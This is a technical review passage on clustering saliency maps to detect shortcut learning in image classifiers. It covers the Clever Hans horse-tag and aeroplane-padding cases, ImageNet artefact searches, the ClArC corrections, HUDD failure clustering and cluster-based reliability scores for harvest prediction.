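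When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph or added it to a picture of a car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer. Cutting out the tag also removed the high relevance from that corner of its map and left the rest unchanged, while the neural network's output and map did not change. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the neural network.

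Comparing accuracy with and without a feature isn't enough to show whether a model relies on it. Both models recognised horses more often when a hurdle was present, but only the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdles. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Horses that jump a hurdle tend to face the camera, which gives them a tall, narrow outline, and the network did well on pictures with that outline.

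### The padding around aeroplanes

The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the researchers shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side, filled the missing strips by repeating the edge pixels, and cropped the result to the central 227 × 227 square. A 4:3 photograph shrinks to 256 × 192 and gets 32 rows of padding at the top and bottom, of which about 17 on each side remain after cropping. If the photograph shows a plane in flight, those rows are usually plain blue.

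For "aeroplane", the eigenvalues of the network's maps had several large gaps, which suggests the network used distinct strategies. One small cluster contained maps with high relevance along the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this pattern when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

They then tested the idea by making the pictures square in other ways. They cropped the photograph, mirrored its edge, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. For pictures of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score on average. Noise lowered it most and sky blue much less. For pictures of other things, plain strips in a fitting colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The effect was stronger for about 3,800 wide photographs, padded at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright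 ones, padded at the sides.

This check is close to a systematic perturbation test because it applies several controlled changes to thousands of pictures. However, it measures the average change in the score, not whether each picture's map moved to another cluster.

Most of the network's evidence for aeroplanes lay on the aeroplanes, so it did not depend mainly on the padding. Even so, Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false detections. Their result also matters for anyone who rotates or shifts test images, because a model may treat whatever fills the empty margins as evidence. It's worth trying more than one kind of filling.

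### Searching a thousand classes

Inspecting eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. Anders and colleagues (2019, final version 2022) automated this step with the score $\tau$, which ranks classes by how well their clusters separate.

They measured the separation with Fisher discriminant analysis. Let $x_i$ be the coordinates that spectral clustering gives to map $i$, $\mu_k$ the average of cluster $k$, and $\mu$ the average of all the maps. The scatter within clusters and the scatter between them are

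$$S_w=\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{\top},\qquad S_b=\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}.$$

The analysis looks for directions in which the scatter between clusters, $S_b$, is large and the scatter within clusters, $S_w$, is small. If the maps lie on a line, only the ratio $S_b/S_w$ is needed. Clusters at {0, 2} and {10, 12} have $S_b=50$ and $S_w=4$, so the ratio is 12.5. Moving the second cluster to {3, 5} reduces $S_b$ to 4.5 and the ratio to about 1.1.

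To test the score, the researchers planted a shortcut in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the dataset, each with 20% of the examples of one digit coloured and everything else left white. They trained a small network on each version, then measured its reliance on the colour by colouring every digit in the validation set. A network that had ignored the colour would keep its accuracy of 98 to 99%.

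The score was high for six digits: 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For five of them, accuracy on the fully coloured digits fell below 30%, so the networks had learned the shortcut and SpRAy had found it. The other results were less tidy:

- For 2 and 4, the score was low and the network had barely learned to associate the colour with the digit.
- For 1, the maps separated well, but the colour caused comparatively few errors.
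- For 8, the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but the score was close to zero.

Clustering missed the shortcut for 8 in about the easiest conditions possible, with one artificial colour on a black background. The result for 1 shows that a clear cluster does not guarantee that the feature has much influence on the predictions.

Anders and colleagues then ranked the ImageNet classes for the VGG-16 network and inspected 103 of them by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. The ranking was a good guide to which classes contained a suspicious feature within the top 20, but was about as good as chance within the random 63 and the bottom 20. A very high score is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but a low score does not show that the class is free of suspicious features, and the score seems to be of little use for ranking ordinary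 classes. The researchers judged which features were suspicious, and they acknowledge that this was subjective.

The search found many candidates. Pictures of garbage trucks often had a watermark in the same corner. Some pictures of cartons had Chinese characters across the middle and another watermark at the lower right. The maps for "stole", a kind of shawl, included a cluster with high relevance on the heads of mannequins. The "laptop" class had the most striking score because it contained a large group of nearly identical computer-generated pictures of a laptop lid. Near-copies can form a cluster in any dataset, and so can altered versions of one photograph in a perturbation test.

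Anders and colleagues also clustered relevance maps from the network's inner layers. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", where some pictures had a grey border and a watermark, the clusters separated best at the input. For "swimming trunks", they separated best at an inner layer. To see which clusters were responsible, the researchers left out one of the 32 clusters at a time and recomputed the score. The two clusters that contributed most contained good pictures of swimming trunks, so someone who inspected only the most distinct cluster would have missed the third, which contained bare male upper bodies. These often accompany swimming trunks but don't define them.

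### Removing the shortcuts

Once clustering has identified the pictures that contain a shortcut, there are two ways to use them to correct the model. Anders and colleagues call these augmentative and projective class artifact compensation, or A-ClArC and P-ClArC.

A-ClArC adds the artefact to pictures of other classes and continues training the network. If trucks, cartons and dogs all carry the same watermark, the watermark no longer helps to identify trucks. Some of the original networks had an accuracy of only 10% when every digit was coloured. After A-ClArC, all of them did nearly as well on the coloured digits as on normal test data.

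The results on ImageNet were mixed when the researchers pasted the artefacts into the pictures. Retraining clearly helped with the Chinese characters and with the cutting pattern that marks pictures of jigsaw puzzles, and helped slightly with the mannequin heads. It made little difference with the garbage-truck watermark, because adding that watermark to every picture had hardly lowered accuracy before retraining. As with the digit 1, the cluster was far from the other maps and its maps highlighted the artefact, yet the artefact had little effect on other pictures. One reason may be that such artefacts nearly always appear alongside valid evidence, so a network can learn them without depending on them.

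P-ClArC avoids retraining. It estimates the direction $v$ in the network's internal activations that distinguishes pictures with the artefact from pictures without it. It then gives every picture the same value along that direction:

$$h(a)=(I-vv^{\top})\,a+vv^{\top}z.$$

Here $a$ is the picture's activation, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the artefact. For example, if $v=(1,0)$ and the component of $z$ along $v$ is 0.2, an activation of $a=(3,5)$ becomes $(0.2,5)$.

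However, $v$ can also include features that merely accompany the artefact. When the researchers tried to stop a model that classified faces as male or female from relying on shirt collars, the correction also suppressed uncovered ears, which were common in the pictures with collars. Overall accuracy fell, although some of this drop is expected when the test data contain the same shortcut.

### Using clusters to label hidden groups

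Many methods for correcting a model require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. In their April 2026 paper *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender tested whether SpRAy can supply these labels. They knew the true labels, so they could measure how often the clusters matched them.

They used five image collections, each with two classes, one valid feature and one shortcut. For four of the collections, they made two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the shortcut and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other was split 98% to 2%. The smallest groups therefore had only ten images each, eight for training and two for validation. The fifth collection, microscope pictures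 of ovarian follicles, contained a natural shortcut, and they left its proportions unchanged.

The last column of this table gives the range of label accuracy over the groups that SpRAy produced:

| Collection | Valid feature | Shortcut | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | brightness of a small red square | brightness of the background | 82–100% symmetric, 98–100% asymmetric |
| Smiling faces | smile | opacity of a watermark in the lower right corner | 20–99% symmetric, no usable labels asymmetric |
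| Blond hair | hair colour | gender | no usable labels in either version |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | signs of cancer | colour cast that differs between two hospitals | one class only in the symmetric version, 65–100% asymmetric |
| Follicles | layers of cells | size of the follicle | 63–97% |

These percentages measure how many of the faces placed in each group belong there, not how much of the true group was found. For example, SpRAy placed 30 of the non-smiling faces in the group with an opaque watermark, but only six (20%) belonged there. The true group had ten faces, so SpRAy found more than half of it.

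Even these figures are probably better than most testers could expect. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They also tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

To see how much the errors matter, they ran four correction methods with the true labels and with SpRAy's labels. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to the groups the model does worst on. P-ClArC works as described above, and RR-ClArC penalises the model during further training if its output is sensitive to the direction of the shortcut.

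The measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four combinations of class and shortcut. Without any correction, its average over the five dataset versions with usable labels was 63.7%. Averaging the published results for each method over the same five versions gives:

| Correction method | With true labels | With SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
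| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

SpRAy's labels kept about three quarters of the average improvement. This average excludes the four dataset versions for which SpRAy produced no usable labels, so these methods could not have run on them without another source of labels. A fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It generates altered images that change the model's answer, and a teacher marks whether the answer *should* have changed. In the experiment, the teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. CFKD averaged 85.0% on the same five versions.

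The individual results vary a lot. On the follicles, RR-ClArC did 11 percentage points worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, and ended up below the uncorrected model. On the symmetric squares, it did 7 points better with SpRAy's labels, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Label quality can't explain a difference that large. Delzer and Bender point to the validation data, where two images per small group are too few to choose the best version of a model reliably.

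### Why small groups and complex features cause trouble

Ten images can form a cluster only if their maps resemble one another more than they resemble the other 490 maps. Ten squares on a bright background are nearly interchangeable, but ten faces differ in pose, hair, lighting and expression, so their maps may have little in common even if the model used the same shortcut for all of them.

Chance patterns can also keep SpRAy from finding small groups. In the tissue samples, a few pictures had a black bar across them, all by chance in the same class, and SpRAy grouped the pictures by the bar instead of the colour cast. It often grouped the pictures of blond and dark-haired people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for something else, but the network may have used the bar or the background, so such clusters could show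 a tester a shortcut they didn't know to look for.

Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because SpRAy had trouble separating pictures by colour cast even when there were plenty on both sides. In the asymmetric tissue samples, one class had 250 pictures from each of the two hospitals, but SpRAy's labels for those two groups were only 71% and 65% correct, where guessing would give 50%. In the other class, only ten pictures came from the rarer hospital, yet 9 of the 11 pictures in SpRAy's small group came from there.

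The watermark result is more surprising, since SpRAy became known for finding a source tag on horse photographs. But that tag was either present or absent, while every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Any cut-off between "transparent" and "opaque" divides a continuous range, so the maps on either side of it can be almost the same.

Clear-looking maps did not guarantee good clusters. For the faces, maps that looked sensible often failed to separate into clusters, while the squares gave excellent clusters from maps that looked worse. Good clusters seem to depend on the maps being alike within a group and different between groups.

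### Which shortcuts form clusters

Clustering ordinary saliency maps works best for a shortcut that sits in one place, covers few other features, and appears in some pictures of a class but not in others. The source tag, the garbage-truck watermark and the plain strips around the aeroplanes fit this description. Maps of pictures that share one of these shortcuts have high values in the same cells, which is what a distance between maps measures.

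A colour cast affects the whole image, so a saliency map can't pick it out as a separate region. A network that recognises tissue by its tint may highlight the same cells as one that recognises it by the shape of the nuclei. Saliency maps usually add up the relevance of the three colour channels, which discards the channel differences that could distinguish the two networks. For example, a pixel with relevance 0.6 in red and 0.1 each in green and blue gets the same total, 0.8, as a pixel with 0.6 in blue and 0.1 each in red and green. Anders and colleagues kept the channels separate for the coloured digits, which probably helped them find most of the planted colours.

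Texture that covers the whole object causes a similar problem, and so does any shortcut that overlaps the valid evidence. For example, a follicle's size and its layers of cells occupy the same pixels, as do many of the features that distinguish men's faces from women's. If a shortcut moves around the picture, its maps can scatter over many clusters, although they may still form one if the shortcut often appears in the same few positions.

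The squares are an exception to the rule about location. Their shortcut, the brightness of the background, fills almost the whole picture, yet it gave the best labels. Delzer and Bender clustered maps from inner layers, where different channels can respond to different properties at the same place. For the squares, a layer near the middle of the network separated bright and dark backgrounds more clearly than one near the end. For the other collections, the last layers usually worked best. Clustering can therefore reveal a whole-picture shortcut if the shortcut is simple and the tester finds a layer that represents it well, but it is unlikely to do so with pixel maps alone.

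A shortcut that the model uses for every picture in a class is also easy to miss, because there is no other strategy to separate it from. The Fisher vector classifier recognised nearly all boats by the water, and its maps for "boat" formed one main group with one or two weakly connected smaller ones. The average map of the class still revealed the shortcut, because relevance was high along the bottom of the picture. The tester should therefore look at the prototype map even if there is only one cluster.

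### Clustering activations instead of maps

Some methods group pictures by the network's internal activations instead of by saliency maps. Activations record what the network has computed about a picture, so they can in principle reveal a colour or texture wherever it appears. But activations alone don't show whether that feature affected the output.

Anders and colleagues showed that an existing method, which looks for outliers in a model's activations, can miss shortcuts. In one dataset, they added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures, as a shortcut. In another, they added it to a tenth of all pictures and labelled those "aeroplane", as an attacker might. The method found the attacker's pictures perfectly but did barely better than chance on the shortcut. The shortcut was harder to find because an aeroplane with a grey patch is still mostly like other aeroplanes, while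 a dog labelled "aeroplane" stands out. The experiment did not test saliency maps on the same pictures, so it doesn't show that saliency maps would have done better.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler had more success with the network that learned to tell cats from dogs by a red or blue patch. They clustered its activations at four layers, with two clusters at each of the first three and three at the last. A picture could take any of 24 paths through these clusters, but 9,997 of 10,000 pictures took one of just three. One path contained 4,578 pictures, nearly all of them dogs with a blue patch. It also contained 52 cats, at least 50 of which had a blue patch, so the network grouped the pictures by patch rather than by animal. A second path did the same for red patches, and the third contained 847 pictures with patches of many colours, about half of them cats.

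The patch was obvious here because the researchers had added it and knew its colour in every picture. When the shortcut is unknown, a path is only a list of pictures, and someone has to work out what they have in common, whereas a saliency map at least shows where in each picture to look.

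## Clusters as failure causes and as reliability scores

Testers can also use clusters of saliency maps to study a model's mistakes. One way is to cluster only the maps for images the model got wrong, in the hope that the mistakes in each cluster share a single cause. Another is to cluster the maps for right and wrong predictions together and use each cluster's error rate to judge new predictions. The studies that did this come closest to the full method, and one of them applied known perturbations to its images before clustering.

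### HUDD and the causes of a network's errors

Car safety standards require engineers to identify the situations in which a system might fail. For a neural network, this can mean looking through thousands of misclassified pictures. To reduce this work, Hazem Fahmy and three colleagues developed HUDD with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. They describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*.

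HUDD makes LRP maps of every misclassified picture at each internal layer of the network. These maps record the relevance of neurons instead of pixels. At the eighth layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, each map has 169 positions in 256 feature maps, or 43,264 values. HUDD computes the Euclidean distance between every two maps from the same layer and clusters them hierarchically. It then scores each clustering by

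$$\mathrm{WICD}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{|C_j|}{|C|}\,D_j,$$

where $K$ is the number of clusters, $|C_j|$ the number of pictures in cluster $j$, $|C|$ the number of misclassified pictures, and $D_j$ the average distance between two maps in cluster $j$. Two clusters of 60 and 40 pictures with average distances of 2 and 3 score $(0.6\times2+0.4\times3)/2=1.2$. Within each layer, HUDD chooses the number of clusters beyond which the score barely falls. It then keeps the layer with the lowest score.

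This rule may favour small layers even when their clusters are no better, because Euclidean distance grows with the number of values. If the typical difference per value is the same, distances at AlexNet's eighth layer are about 3.25 times as large as those at its tenth, which has 4,096 values.

The researchers tested HUDD on six networks. Four used simulated pictures of eyes or faces, and two used real photographs of faces or traffic signs. An engineer who looks at five pictures per cluster would inspect from 1.5% of the errors for gaze direction to 23% for facial landmarks.

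To check whether the clusters were meaningful, they used the simulator's own settings, such as head angle or eyelid position. They compared each setting's variance within a cluster with its variance over all the errors. For example, if the variance of the gaze angle is 400 over all the errors and 100 within a cluster, the reduction is 75%. At least one setting had a reduction of 50% or more in every cluster for the gaze and head-pose networks, in 96% of clusters for facial landmarks, and in 57% for drowsiness. However, they did not compare the clusters with random groups, and the landmark network had 54 coordinates, any of which could show a reduction.

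A stricter check also required a plausible cause, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two classes. It was passed by 13 of 15 gaze clusters (the paper elsewhere gives the total as 16), 15 of 17 head-pose clusters and 8 of 14 drowsiness clusters. The two head-pose clusters that failed contained faces with visible white teeth, which the training pictures lacked. The check could not measure teeth because nobody had listed them as a possible cause, but they were noticeable in the clusters.

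The short software paper *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) distinguishes four causes of failure: borderline cases, gaps in the training data, missing classes, and unrealistic simulated pictures. Retraining can help with borderline cases and data gaps. Engineers have to add missing classes, such as one for closed eyes, which have no correct gaze direction.

### What the clusters added to retraining

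HUDD also uses the clusters to choose new training pictures. It compares a large set of unlabelled pictures with the clusters and selects those closest to known errors. In the experiments, it selected at most 30 new pictures for every 100 errors in a cluster. Engineers label the selected pictures, and HUDD duplicates some of them so that every cluster has equal weight in retraining.

The researchers compared this with two baselines that labelled the same number of new pictures but chose them at random. One baseline retrained the network on all of these pictures, the other only on those it got wrong. The results are averages over ten runs:

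| Network | Errors | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Drowsiness | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

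HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but most of the gain came from more labelled images. The average gain was 14.2 points with HUDD and 13.2 with the better baseline, so choosing images by cluster added about one point.

HUDD's lead over the baselines may be slightly overstated, because HUDD chose new pictures for their similarity to errors in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set. The baselines didn't use those errors to choose pictures. Testing on a separate set of pictures would show how much of the lead remains.

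### Nine known causes and 99 ways to cluster

Nobody knows the true cause of most natural errors, so it is hard to say whether a cluster has found it. Attaoui and colleagues, who include three of HUDD's four developers, avoided this problem by creating failures themselves. They took pictures that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. They used nine alterations:

- four that affect the whole picture: noise, blur, darkness, and scaling (a smaller picture on a black background)
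- four that cover or change part of a face: a hand, a mask, sunglasses and eyeglasses
- an everyday object, such as a washing machine, on the back seat of a car

The six networks estimated gaze direction, drowsiness, head pose, who was on the back seat, the steering angle and the position of other cars. The researchers applied the four whole-picture alterations to pictures for every network, the four facial alterations only to those for the head-pose network, and the object only to those for the back-seat network. This gave 29 combinations of network and cause, each with 20 to 90 pictures. For each network, the researchers also added as many natural failures as there were pictures for each cause.

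The researchers then compared 99 pipelines, each combining one of 11 kinds of features with PCA, UMAP or no dimension reduction, and with k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN clustering. Three kinds of features were HUDD's internal maps, ordinary LRP maps of the pixels, and features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. The other eight came from four general image networks trained to recognise ImageNet's everyday objects, each used with and without fine-tuning, or further training, on pictures from the task.

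Their main measure was cluster purity, the share of a cluster's pictures that belong to its most common known cause:

$$P_C=\max_f \frac{|C_f|}{|C|},$$

where $|C|$ is now the size of the cluster and $|C_f|$ the number of its pictures with cause $f$. A cluster with 13 blurred pictures out of 20 has a purity of 65%. A cause counted as covered if at least one cluster consisted of it to 90% or more.

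Pipelines that used HUDD maps, LRP maps or an autoencoder had a median purity of 65% and a maximum of 70%. With general image features and no fine-tuning, the median was 80% and the maximum 96%. The combination of UMAP and DBSCAN gave these averages over the six networks:

| Features | Purity | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|
| HUDD maps | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| LRP pixel maps | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| VGG-16, not fine-tuned | 94.3% | 96.7% |
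| ResNet-50, not fine-tuned | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3, not fine-tuned | 90.7% | 100% |

Fine-tuning made the general features much worse. ResNet-50's purity fell from 94.9% to 44.9%, probably because the extra training used only unaltered pictures and the model lost features that could have identified noise or blur.

Small clusters don't explain the VGG-16 pipeline's advantage over saliency maps. They make high purity easier to reach, and the pipeline in the table produced 174 of them for 28 covered causes. But when the researchers replaced DBSCAN with k-means, VGG-16 features formed only 24 clusters and still had a purity of 91.0%, against 49.0% for HUDD maps.

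The choice of clustering algorithm also affected coverage. With HUDD maps and UMAP, K-means found nearly pure clusters for only 4.2% of the failure causes, while DBSCAN found them for 76.7%. Rare causes were harder to cover for every leading pipeline. The VGG-16 pipeline with DBSCAN covered 85% of the causes that each made up less than 18% of the failures, and all of the more common ones.

### Whether maps miss causes that affect every pixel

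Attaoui and colleagues suggest that saliency maps do worse because they can't capture a cause that affects the whole picture. A map shows which pixels influenced the output, and a blurred face with a shadow on the mouth may have a different map from one with a shadow on the eyes. Clustering would then separate the two pictures even though blur caused both failures.

This explanation is plausible, but their coverage figures suggest it is incomplete. The gaze and car-position networks received only whole-picture alterations, and the pipeline of HUDD maps, UMAP and DBSCAN covered all four of these causes for both networks. For head pose, the same pipeline covered six of eight causes, so it must have covered at least two of the whole-picture ones. Maps can therefore separate some blurred, dark, noisy or shrunken pictures, though a cluster of two pictures is enough to count as coverage.

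The size of the disadvantage is also uncertain because some of the paper's figures conflict. In its appendix, the 18 pipelines that use HUDD or LRP maps have purities from 43% to 63%, with a median of about 52%, all below the 65% given for the whole group. A later comparison gives HUDD maps with UMAP and DBSCAN an average purity of 99% on the altered pictures for gaze, drowsiness and head pose, but the appendix lists 69.6%, 58.7% and 68.3%. The data are public, so someone could recalculate the figures.

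More importantly, purity here measures how well the clusters recover the type of perturbation, which the tester already knows. After blurring some pictures, for example, the tester needs to find out whether the model still uses the same evidence in them.

Low purity can be a good sign when clusters are used to score reliability. Suppose a test set has 80 unaltered pictures and 80 each with noise, blur, darkness and scaling. If none of these perturbations changes the model's evidence, clean and altered maps will mix evenly, so average purity will be only 20% while cluster retention will be high. In the actual experiment the model failed on every picture, so its evidence had probably changed in many of them, but not necessarily in a different way for each perturbation.

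General image features have the opposite limitation. VGG-16 can separate dark pictures from blurred ones because they look different, even if neither alteration affects the model under test. Its clusters are useful for finding the conditions in which a model fails, but the tester still needs the model's own saliency maps to see which parts of the image it used in those conditions.

The results for natural failures fit this distinction. On three networks, the researchers used simulator settings to identify likely causes, such as a gaze angle close to a class border. HUDD maps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines, at 92%, and covered 91% of the causes. The VGG-16 pipeline had 87% purity and covered all the causes. Maps did comparatively well here, perhaps because the causes concerned the eyes and head, which the networks were meant to examine.

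### Scoring predictions by cluster

To estimate a cluster's error rate, the tester has to include correct predictions as well as failures. Fifty misclassified faces may have saliency maps concentrated on the mouth, but the model may have classified 5,000 other faces correctly with similar maps.

Jana Kierdorf and Ribana Roscher did this in *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*. Their network classified cauliflower plants, photographed from above, as ready or not ready to harvest within three days. The task is difficult because leaves usually hide the head, so farm workers normally reach inside and feel its size.

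Kierdorf and Roscher made maps for 196 validation images, reduced each from 65,536 values to 50 with PCA, and grouped them by spectral clustering. They kept 50 values because these captured 95% of the variance and the eigenvalues showed no clear gap to use as a cutoff. They chose eight clusters, partly because this number separated right and wrong predictions well. They assigned each of 194 test images to a cluster using its five nearest neighbours among the validation maps.

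With Grad-CAM, about 95% of the predictions in cluster 5 were wrong, and the cluster contained more than 70% of all validation errors. In the next worst cluster, 30% of the predictions were wrong, or six images. The researchers then switched every prediction in cluster 5 from "ready" to "not ready" or the reverse. Accuracy on the test images rose from 72.41% to 88.14%.

Each cluster's "reliability score" is its share of wrong predictions, so a high score means low reliability. Cluster 5 has a score of about 0.95. Swapping labels works only with two classes, but the score could also serve as a warning in tasks with more classes.

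Whether this worked depended on the saliency method. The occlusion maps often looked like noise, and wrong predictions were spread across all eight of their clusters, at 10% to 30% in each. Kierdorf and Roscher considered LIME unsuitable because its image segments did not match meaningful parts of the plants.

The sample is small. The accuracy gain on the validation images implies that only about 30 of them were in cluster 5. After the swap, 171 of 194 test images were classified correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 92% if the images are independent. They may not be, because they all come from one field on four dates and some may show the same plants. The original test accuracy of 72.41% would equal 140.5 of the 194 images, which is not a whole number, so it may be an average over batches.

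### How a blank map could reveal the label

In a two-class task, a network without useful evidence should be wrong about half the time, as if it were guessing. An error rate of 95% is strange because it requires outputs that are strongly related to the true classes, but in reverse. The average map for cluster 5 suggested to the researchers that the network had found no distinctive features in these images, which would not explain such a high error rate.

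The paper doesn't state which class the Grad-CAM maps explain. If it was the true class, the maps could have revealed the label. This is an inference from how Grad-CAM works, and the paper doesn't confirm it.

The network was a ResNet18, which averages its last feature maps and multiplies the averages by a set of weights for each class. During training with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the two class scores are equal and opposite:

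$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_{\text{ready}}}=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_{\text{not ready}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Each step therefore pushes the two sets of weights in opposite directions, and they can end up as rough mirror images. So can the two Grad-CAM maps before ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Suppose the network outputs "ready", and four cells have values of 3, 1, 2 and −0.5 for that class. The Grad-CAM map for "ready" is then (3, 1, 2, 0). For "not ready" the values are roughly −3, −1, −2 and 0.5, so the map is (0, 0, 0, 0.5). The true-class map therefore shows clear evidence if the plant really is ready, and is nearly blank if it isn't.

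The same happens when the network outputs "not ready" for a plant that is ready. A cluster of blank maps would therefore contain both kinds of error, and the errors in cluster 5 were split equally between the two. Swapping the labels in that cluster would also raise accuracy on test images, as long as their maps also explained the true class. But making such a map on a farm would require already knowing whether the plant was ready.

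One possible innocent explanation is that the field contains a group of plants in which the usual signs of readiness are reversed. But it is hard to see what those signs would be, because the errors were equally common in both directions and the cluster's average map highlighted nothing in particular.

Recomputing the maps for the *predicted* class would show whether the leak is the cause, and would take little time for 390 images. A cluster that still had 95% errors would rule the leak out. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025), which compares networks trained with different image alterations, uses the predicted label for its Grad-CAM maps. A warning system built from saliency maps should also use the predicted label, or another target that doesn't depend on the true label.

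### Map stability and the model's own confidence

A cluster-based warning is useful only if it improves on the classifier's own confidence, usually the probability of its top class, because low confidence is already a warning. Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of whether the stability of an image's saliency map under perturbation predicts errors better than that confidence does.

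The closest test with saliency maps is a chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, who looked at where a single map lies instead of how it changes across perturbations. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings their convolutional network reported were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by map raised the share of false findings slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

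Maps did help in one case, when the researchers refitted their warning rule with local labels. They improved the detection of *missed* findings in California by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the vision transformer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule fitted at the original hospital did not produce these gains, so a new hospital would need its own labelled X-rays.

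Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested perturbations directly, but measured the stability of predictions instead of maps. They altered each image in six mild ways: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share $S$ of altered copies that keep the original label with the average change $D$ in confidence:

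$$C=\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12(1-D).$$

If five of six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the score is about 0.87.

Over 201 evaluations, this score was worse than confidence at detecting errors on clean images in every family of models. For convolutional networks whose main layers stayed fixed, it did worse by 0.057 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

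The reason lies partly in the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the two highest class scores on the clean image. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in all the class scores under a perturbation. Kalita and Singh prove that the label can change only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3, so the margin is 2. A perturbation lowers the first by 1.2 and raises the second by 0.9. The scores are now 3.8 and 3.9, so the label changes. If the other scores don't move, the right-hand side is $\sqrt2\times1.5\approx2.12$, just above the margin.

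Whether a label stays the same thus depends on the margin and on how far the scores move. The margin is already known from the clean image, so stability can add information only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. On clean data the difference was slight, and the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance (0.515).

The two exceptions both occurred where confidence is misleading. When the images already contained noise, consistency detected errors better than the margin did, but the gain did not carry over to kinds of corruption that the researchers had not used for fitting. Consistency also separated clean images from adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the model, with a score of 0.83 against 0.37 for confidence.

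These results don't settle the question for saliency maps, because a map can move from the horse to the fence while all the class scores stay the same. A measure of prediction stability would miss that change. But map stability, too, has to differ between right and wrong predictions that have equal confidence.

Some evidence suggests that map stability is partly independent of confidence. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeatedly ran SHAP, a method that assigns a share of the output to each input feature, on the same trained model. Explanations usually varied more for uncertain predictions, but even for confident ones, the order of the features could differ between two runs about as much as random orders would. However, this variation comes from the method's randomness, so it may not indicate whether the prediction is right.

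*An approach based on class activation maps* found that the similarity between two models' maps hardly depended on whether both models were right, one was wrong, or both were wrong. This comparison changed the model and kept the image fixed, so it doesn't directly test perturbations, but it is some evidence against expecting wrong predictions to have conspicuously different maps.

Choosing whatever gives the most stable maps would not solve the problem either. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) tested eight ways of turning files into images for a network to recognise malware. The ranking by map stability under noise was nearly the reverse of the ranking by faithfulness, and the format with the most faithful maps came seventh for stability.

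Some developers already act on map stability without treating it as an error predictor. *CAMEO* flags training images of skin whose Grad-CAM maps change under slight noise and alters the backgrounds of those images more strongly during training. This may be a sensible precaution even if the flagged images don't have a higher error rate.

A direct test could use photographs from a condition in which the model makes a reasonable number of errors. For each photograph, the tester would record the model's confidence, the stability of its prediction, and the stability of the saliency map for the predicted class. One warning rule would use only confidence and prediction stability, and another would add map stability. The tester would then check how well each rule ranks new photographs by likelihood of error. The new photographs would preferably come from a different camera or site, and all versions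 of a photograph would stay on the same side of the split.

Map stability must also be useful enough to justify the extra computation. Measuring confidence takes one run of the model, while checking whether the prediction is stable across a photograph and 15 altered copies takes 16. The saliency maps require further computation, especially with occlusion.

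## Telling a change in the model from a fault in the saliency method

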